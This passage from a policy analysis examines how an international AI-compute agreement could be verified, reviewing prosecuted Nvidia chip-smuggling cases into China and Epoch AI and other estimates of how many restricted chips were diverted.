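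In reply to the critique, AI Futures Project said that its team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system of governance. Even without one, the team thinks that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. In the comments on Mowshowitz's review, the team put the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%, and the chance of a successful covert programme at 10%.

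The threat of destroying both countries' data centres also seems disproportionate to a hidden stock of a few hundred thousand chips. A president might well decide that such a small breach didn't justify carrying out the threat, and a cheating government could count on that. The sanctions in MIRI's treaty would be easier to use. If China expected no response even to unambiguous evidence, it could risk diverting more chips than the supplement estimates.

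### Getting rid of the chips

Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calls this stock "dry tinder". AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available, which makes the one-day figure hard to believe. A smaller speed-up would still leave inspectors and governments little time to react.

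Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories, at least at first, and letting AI improve slowly through software. The parties could add chips later if this went badly, but they would struggle to destroy valuable chips once they were built. But software leaks to covert programmes, which Forethought would limit with better security and with algorithms that work only at large scale or run badly on other hardware. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges that a plan built mainly on limiting compute might be easier to enforce.

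The reader who wanted AI Futures Project to consider dismantling the industry would go much further, and have the United States and China destroy a large part of the existing GPUs, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The reader guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading AIs again would take 10–20 years even if everyone tried, which would leave time to revive the agreement. Factories are also easier to police than ideas, and the reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The reader's revised guess was that the initial stock-market crash might be two to three times as large as under Plan A.

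AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it still worried about 100,000 hidden GPUs. It illustrated the risk with a scenario set in 2040, when the world has learned to live without AI chips. Talks about restarting AI safely drag on, while a covert programme has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. If its GPUs were H100s, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, slightly less than was used to train Grok 3. With the better algorithms, that would be equivalent to 3.5 × 10^27 to 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP using the old ones. Under Plan A, the same GPUs would be 0.05% of the 2029 stock.

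The reader put the chance that espionage would uncover such a programme at over 70%, and thought that countries that had blown up their own lithography machines would then probably bomb it. A government that foresaw this wouldn't try. Another reader expected hidden stocks to shrink as officials changed their minds, staff talked and owners sold chips to buy-back schemes. These points are reasonable, but a 30% chance of escaping discovery is a large risk when nobody else has the chips to compete. The risk is greater if algorithms become very efficient, because a covert programme would then need fewer chips.

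The factories might also be harder to eliminate than the reader hoped. Another participant cited press reports that in 2025 a Chinese team including former ASML engineers built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind used to make the most advanced chips. The effort began around 2019, and the government reportedly wants working chips from the machine by 2028. This suggests that rebuilding would take years even with experienced staff, but inspectors would still have to look for secret factories as well as secret data centres.

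Some arguments for a shutdown don't depend on hidden chips. Zvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts Plan A would work. Soares thinks people who use AIs to study how to make AI safe are likely to reach wrong answers. AI Futures Project objects to a complete stop mainly because it thinks the agreement would probably break down eventually.

### The questions in dispute

No measurement can settle whether a president would act on bad news. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about facts:

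- How many chips could a state get by smuggling, by retiring working chips and by falsifying sales or production records? A total near 1% of the world's compute would leave the covert programme far behind the leading companies, while 5% would bring it much closer.
- Could inspectors or spies find the chips, and how soon? The answer depends on the size of the site, how many people know about it and how long the state can hold up a visit.
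- What could a given stock do? The two camps disagree about how fast algorithms will improve and whether the improvements will work on a small number of chips. It also matters how long those chips would last without replacements.

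## How restricted chips have been smuggled to China

Smuggling is the best-documented way of getting chips for a covert programme, because American prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips sent to China. What counts as smuggling depends on the date of the sale, because the export rules have changed repeatedly since 2022.

### What the rules have barred

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip above set performance limits. BIS wanted to stop such chips from helping China to develop nuclear weapons, analyse intelligence and run surveillance, according to the rule quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered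 Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them too.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Companies were then unsure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

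It was unclear whether American firms needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said they did, though it let the subsidiaries keep using chips they had already bought. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, concludes that such sales may have gone on for over a year. Nobody seems to know how many chips were sold. Because the buyers got them openly, these chips will probably never appear in a smuggling case.

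The US government also loosened some export rules. In January 2026 it changed its licensing rules to reopen sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, three months after a Texas trader pleaded guilty to smuggling H200s.

By contrast, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Shipments to qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule closes a gap that several of the schemes below relied on. Previously, sellers could generally ship to Malaysia or Thailand without a licence, so a smuggler needed only a plausible buyer there.

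BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American goods. A rule extending these restrictions to affiliates would make it harder for a blacklisted company to buy through a sister firm. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year, and PolicyRisk's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* notes a further suspension until 10 January 2027.

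### Orders through front companies

Most of the public detail about how smugglers work comes from a few prosecutions. Only the Hao Global case and one defendant's part in the Supermicro case have led to guilty pleas, and everything else in the table is an allegation.

| Case | Period | Goods involved | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for Thai companies | May 2023 to April 2024 | 750 servers for about $170 million, then 500 more; neither sale went through | Charges against three people in March 2026 |
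| Supermicro | October 2023 to at least August 2025 | About $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
| Tampa front company | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 A100 chips | Prosecutors' allegations, as reported in May 2026 |

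The failed Thai orders show that an alert seller can stop a smuggling attempt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English placed the larger order in the name of a Thai company and certified that the servers were not going to China. The order was for 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips. English paid over $20 million towards it in January 2024.

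Before a compliance review that month, English asked the seller, a Californian hardware company, to copy two partners into the emails. The seller noticed that the company of one partner, Stanley Yi Zheng, was in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand. English allegedly tried again in April in the name of another Thai company, but that order also failed. In messages that investigators later obtained, Zheng told a partner to remove every mention of China from a pitch to potential recruits because they would attract the US government's attention.

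Gerut describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China. The men allegedly got 400 A100s through by way of Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement disrupted two other attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s.

### Chips sold inside the United States

Operation Gatekeeper was an American investigation into a network that shipped Nvidia chips to China, Hong Kong and other destinations. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Hsu and others misstated the goods and their recipients on shipping papers. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers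 from China to help pay for the scheme. At the 2025 price of about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, or 1% of the example fleet of 500,000.

Prosecutors separately charged two other men and allege that Fanyue Gong's group obtained chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

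The other man, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After US authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly led discussions about what story might get it released. Across the whole operation, the authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

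A sale to an American customer needs no export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask where the chips will end up. By the time the chips leave the country, they may have a different owner and label. An agreement that checked only imports and exports would have the same weakness.

### An executive at the seller

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse two people who worked for the manufacturer: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. An outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly worked with them. The account below comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

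Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The executives and the defendants allegedly produced false documents so that the manufacturer's staff would approve the sales.

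The $2.5 billion in the charges is what the company in Southeast Asia spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors separately say that at least $510 million of servers were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The group allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to hide the missing machines. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas before a later Commerce Department inspection, including by moving labels and serial numbers onto them.

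Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is at large.

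### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who is at large. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Shao allegedly arranged shipments to China and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

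Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from official and press accounts, reports that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and told Sun that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If so, the hold stopped orders in Megaspeed's name, but Megaspeed kept buying.

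C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion, and cites press reports that the company was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The figure covers all of these imports, so it is not an estimate of smuggling. Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, though C4ADS found the ownership hard to determine.

US officials opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. Even then, it cited only a "significant risk" of diversion, as quoted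 in ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed says its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Politics may explain part of the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of US technology controls, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the blacklisting then stalled for months. The blacklisting went through about two weeks after leaks alleged an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part in the smuggling, and according to Inquisitr the indictment doesn't allege wrongdoing by Alice Huang.

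### Traces in public records

Researchers without police powers have found some of the trade in public documents. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through third countries between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total and averaged about $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

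C4ADS says these totals almost certainly understate the trade. It could count only chips that a document mentioned explicitly, so it would miss any that smugglers described as generic computer parts. The shortfall may be large, since $13.4 million is less than 3% of what prosecutors in the Supermicro case say went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) draws on more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese military and government, which Costello's firm, WireScreen, used to trace a network of 374 companies. Nvidia's A100, H100, A800 and H800 kept appearing in the records after each round of restrictions, often by name and in official military notices. Military buyers came to rely more on intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. FDD, citing the *New York Times*,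 says the chips were meant for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games.

A procurement notice may show only what a unit wanted, and some of the A800s and H800s could have entered China legally before October 2023. Costello concludes that the controls caused shortages and delays but did not stop the military from getting American chips.

WireScreen also found records that described servers as Chinese to disguise the American chips inside them. Inspectors would miscount if they relied on the maker's name on a server, so they would have to identify the chips inside.

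### Why sellers and the government missed it

Smuggling is very profitable. One of the alleged partners in the Thai orders wrote that each order made millions of dollars in profit. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors grey markets in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good" and that the industry's compliance habits had not kept up. Sellers also make money from these orders, so a salesperson who asks awkward questions may lose a large commission.

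A chip can also pass through several companies after its designer sells it. Jensen Huang told senators that any diversion probably happened at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. This explanation is convenient for Nvidia, but it fits the Hao Global and Supermicro cases, where the false paperwork concerned later steps in the chain. In the Thai case, the chip designer asked who the final user was and got no satisfactory answer, which suggests that designers can still check.

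BIS told sellers what to look for in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its warning signs include:

- a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022
- a company with almost no presence online
- a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers.

BIS also recommends visiting the data centre or sending an independent auditor. It published this advice on 13 May 2025, during the weeks when $510 million of Supermicro's servers were allegedly being shipped to China.

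Such checks work best against outsiders. Liaw allegedly knew what Supermicro's compliance staff would ask for and helped supply it. Warehouse visits are also a poor test if the person being visited has prepared thousands of replicas. BIS advises extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but on the power figures used earlier, 10 megawatts could run about 7,000 H100s, slightly more than would be needed to repeat GPT-4's training run in a hundred days.

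The government had few people to catch smuggling that sellers missed. Gerut reports that the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for export controls in 2027, which would double the workforce. That implies about 540 people now, who handle many products besides AI chips. The Supermicro servers alone cost over five times the requested budget. Congress has already added $44 million, and there is money for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

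A lawyer who defends such cases told Gerut that investigations usually take years. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology for China, but $347 million of that came from two companies that had supplied chipmaking equipment and design software. Bigger fines may make well-known firms more careful, but would do little to deter a front company that can close quickly.

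### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without owning or moving them, by renting time on a data centre in another country. BIS brought in controls on this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says they are meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on physical exports. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".)

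Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In a hundred days, that many chips could do about an eighth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

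Rhodium Group estimates that firm action against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise American compute in 2027 from 6 times what Chinese firms can use to 12 times. If the American total stayed the same, renting, smuggling and licensed H200s would account for about half of the compute available to Chinese firms without those measures.

Renting chips would suit a covert programme less well than it suits a company, because the chips stay in a building that monitors may already know about, and the landlord can look at the customer's power use or cut off access. Under a monitored agreement, renting would be a problem for the inspectors who check how declared chips are used.

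### What carries over to an agreement

The people charged in these cases are traders, brokers and company executives. The Chinese military appears as a customer, and Shao's missile business suggests that at least one alleged smuggler had close links to the state. Oreskovic cites a *New York Times* report, based on US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. China has called the spying claims groundless. None of this shows that the Chinese government organised the smuggling. It may not have needed to, since high prices attracted traders anyway. A government preparing a covert programme could buy from the same people without telling them what the chips were for.

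American investigators had private messages, records of bank transfers, footage from a warehouse camera and a broker who pleaded guilty. Singapore also helped them inspect Megaspeed. They could expect much less evidence and help from a state that controls its own police and customs records, and whose officials would probably not discuss their plan on a commercial messaging app.

Inspectors under an agreement would have some advantages over export officials. American sellers mostly relied on a buyer's word about where servers would go, whereas Plan A sends new chips only to licensed sites, so a Thai front company could not take delivery. The replica servers show why auditors at those sites should do more than read labels. A replica can carry a genuine serial number but can't perform a calculation, so auditors could switch on a random sample of machines and give them work to do. Servers still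 in their boxes would be harder to check, and an agreement might need to limit how long owners can leave them there.

The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for nearly two years, and charges followed about seven months after the August 2025 audit. At the speed of these investigations, a government could finish the year of diversion that AI Futures Project allows for before anyone was charged, even if investigators were suspicious from the start.

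Chips smuggled before an agreement would also be hard to account for in the opening declaration. The manufacturer's records would list the buyer as a company in, say, Texas or Malaysia. When monitors asked to see the chips, that company might no longer exist, or might say it had sold them. The chip balance would then have a gap outside China, and the Chinese government could deny knowing about it. An amnesty might persuade the government to declare many smuggled chips, since it had never promised to keep them out, but it would have no reason to declare the ones it wanted for a covert programme.

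## How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody knows how big a gap smuggled chips would leave in an opening declaration. The most thorough public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, is that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval), with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI had to infer the total from the cases that had come to light.

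Researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips at two points: when the chips leave the legal supply chain outside China, and when they are sold to users inside China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Neither estimate covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that these companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

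### Chips missing from legal channels

Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, excluding attempts it knew had failed. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine tenths of the H100e total, partly because many of their chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model that counts as about 2.5 H100e. The Hao Global case adds only 1,776 chips, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

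The figure of 282,000 may be too high, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China. Its range for Megaspeed runs from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find there. It then subtracts roughly another fifth to allow for incorrect reports.

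The remaining correction is for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and investigators have found a quarter of all diverted chips. It thinks this share is higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

A simplified calculation uses the middle of each range. Supermicro accounts for about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed for 56,000 and the other ten cases for 30,000, a total of roughly 191,000. Subtracting a fifth leaves 153,000. If that is a quarter of the real total, smugglers diverted about 610,000 H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this side of the trade.

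### Chips on sale in China

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors, many of them with dozens of chips. A month later, one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, though the firms may not have obtained them all.

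Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are roughly 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that these sellers handle about 82% of the trade, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Adjusting for this raises the total to nearly 150,000.

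A few very large sellers would push the resale estimate higher. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips between April and July 2025. Fewer reports gave a number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that number to between 20 and 200. Over both years, the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

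### Combining the two

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. Half the results fall below the median, and the middle 90% form the interval. The method shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer, but it can't correct a bad guess about an input.

The researchers then averaged the diversion and resale estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments often include quantities. The combined interval starts at 290,000, which is higher than the bottom of either range (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale). This is because an average is very low only when both numbers are low, which seldom happens if their errors are unrelated. The errors here may be related, since five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat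 wider than the interval, especially at the bottom.

China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100e by the same date. Smuggled chips would therefore be about a fifth of its compute at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the top. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. If that share held at the end of 2025, China had around 2 million H100e, or 800,000 more than it bought legally or made. That is closer to the median than to the top of the range, though customs records could easily miss smuggled chips.

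The simplified diversion calculation also shows which guesses matter most. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Diverted chips (H100e) |
|---|---|
| All inputs at middle values | 610,000 |
| Investigators have found 10% of diversion | 1.5 million |
| Investigators have found 80% of diversion | 190,000 |
| All 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips went to China | 790,000 |
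| None of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China | 430,000 |
| Reports are 94% accurate | 720,000 |
| Reports are 61% accurate | 470,000 |

Almost all of the range in the estimate comes from uncertainty about what share of the smuggling investigators have found. Epoch AI based its central value for that share partly on studies of other crimes, which put detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. The study gives the upper limit for the share as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote.

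### Earlier estimates and why the figures rose

In 2023, when chip smuggling still seemed small, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined how it might work on a large scale. Its *AI chip smuggling into China* modelled two routes. Many shell companies could each buy a few chips from resellers, or a few front companies could pose as cloud providers and buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server builders. IAPS somewhat arbitrarily set the threshold for large-scale smuggling at 25,000 recent chips a year. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations both involve more chips than that, and Megaspeed was a cloud provider that bought directly.

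*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, these chips supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and different sellers may be offering the same chips.

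*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, then used the CNAS figure for 2024 as the starting point for a 2025 estimate. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals for the H100e figures.

| Year | Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
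| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch AI took its ranges for 2024 sellers and their sales from CNAS, so a mistake in those ranges would affect all three estimates.

Much of the rise since 2023 is probably real. Until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, so they had less reason to pay a smuggler. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023. There is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. In April 2025 the US government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China in the next few months.

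By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their total computing power tripled as smugglers switched to more powerful B200s. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is higher than CNAS's 140,000 partly because it covers two years instead of one, and partly because the Supermicro indictment provided better evidence after CNAS had published.

### Nvidia's denial

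Nvidia has long disputed that its chips are being smuggled. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion", which is hard to reconcile with the guilty pleas in the Hao Global and Supermicro cases. Nvidia has a stronger argument about Megaspeed, which affects the estimated total more than anything except Supermicro and the detection rate.

The dispute is over an audit that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and the auditors found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang has said it counted every one. But Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in those warehouses. Two of the eight data centre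 operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Even if Nvidia is right, the simplified calculation falls only to 430,000 H100e. Other evidence would raise the total. Grunewald cites a report, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for all smugglers. Nobody has established how many of the 240,000 chips are also in the Megaspeed figures.

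An updated estimate could also be lower if some servers were counted twice. Epoch AI treated Supermicro's buyer and Megaspeed as separate companies, but prosecutors have since alleged that the Supermicro group diverted servers partly on Megaspeed's behalf.

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't rely on prosecutors or anonymous sources. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the difference would be about 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can arise without smuggling. For example, a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore may count as a Malaysian export to Singapore but a Chinese import from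 Malaysia. Still, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim.

### The smuggled share of the world's chips

Plan A's range of 0.1–1.4% of the world's compute covers one year of diversion, so it is best compared with smuggling in 2025 alone. The table measures smuggling in 2025 against the 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year, and Plan A's range against the 200 million expected at the start of 2029.

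| Estimate | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2025, low | 189,000 | 0.9% |
| Smuggled in 2025, median | 480,000 | 2.4% |
| Smuggled in 2025, high | 1.29 million | 6.4% |
| Plan A, low | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Plan A, high | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

The two ranges barely overlap, and Plan A's includes every way of hiding chips while Epoch AI's covers only smuggling. The bottom of Plan A's range looks particularly optimistic, because it implies that a government using every route in 2028 would get less than half of what private smugglers probably moved in 2025.

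The top of the range is easier to defend, because smuggling may not grow as fast as supply. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips, three times the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If smugglers moved another 480,000 H100e in 2028, that would be 0.24% of the 2029 stock, almost exactly the share that China hides in AI Futures Project's story. To keep their 2025 share, they would have to smuggle ten times as much. Smuggling grew as fast as supply between 2024 and 2025, but the H20 ban helped smugglers, and investigators have since broken up several large operations.

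The number of smuggled chips is also a poor measure of how many chips a state could keep secret. Many smuggled chips belong to companies that use them fairly openly. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. To use such chips in one covert programme, a government would first have to collect them from many owners, who would notice.

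A cheating state could also tolerate less detection than private smugglers can. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of diverted chips have already been discovered. Private smuggling can continue despite this, because other networks carry on when one collapses. But if investigators found a quarter of a government's hidden chips, it could hardly keep denying that it had a programme. Plan A's estimate counts only diversion that leaves no unambiguous evidence, so it would exclude some of what smugglers have achieved.

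On the other hand, the Chinese government didn't hide much of the trade. The imports from Malaysia appear in its own customs statistics. A state that wanted to keep the chips secret could leave them out of those statistics, pay more than commercial buyers and stop sellers from talking to journalists. It could also divert chips already in the country. The number of chips smuggled privately is therefore probably not an upper limit on what such a state could get.

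### What would narrow the range

The easiest way to improve the estimate would be for Nvidia to disclose how many Megaspeed chips it found in the extra warehouses and let someone else check the count. That count could change the total in the simplified calculation by more than 300,000 H100e.

Better evidence on the detection rate would help even more, and serial numbers could provide it. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have tags. Investigators could similarly check smuggled chips against a list of those missing from foreign data centres. If they obtained the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips in China and 250 were on the list, they could infer that the list covered about a quarter of the trade, provided the sample was reasonably random. Such a sample is difficult to get when sellers choose which chips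 to show.

Random inspections outside China would remove the need to guess how much smuggling had gone unnoticed. If inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random from the manufacturers' records and could not find 50 of them, they could estimate that about 5% of exported chips were missing, with a margin of error of between one and two percentage points. Some of the missing chips might have broken or changed hands legally, so inspectors would have to follow up each one.

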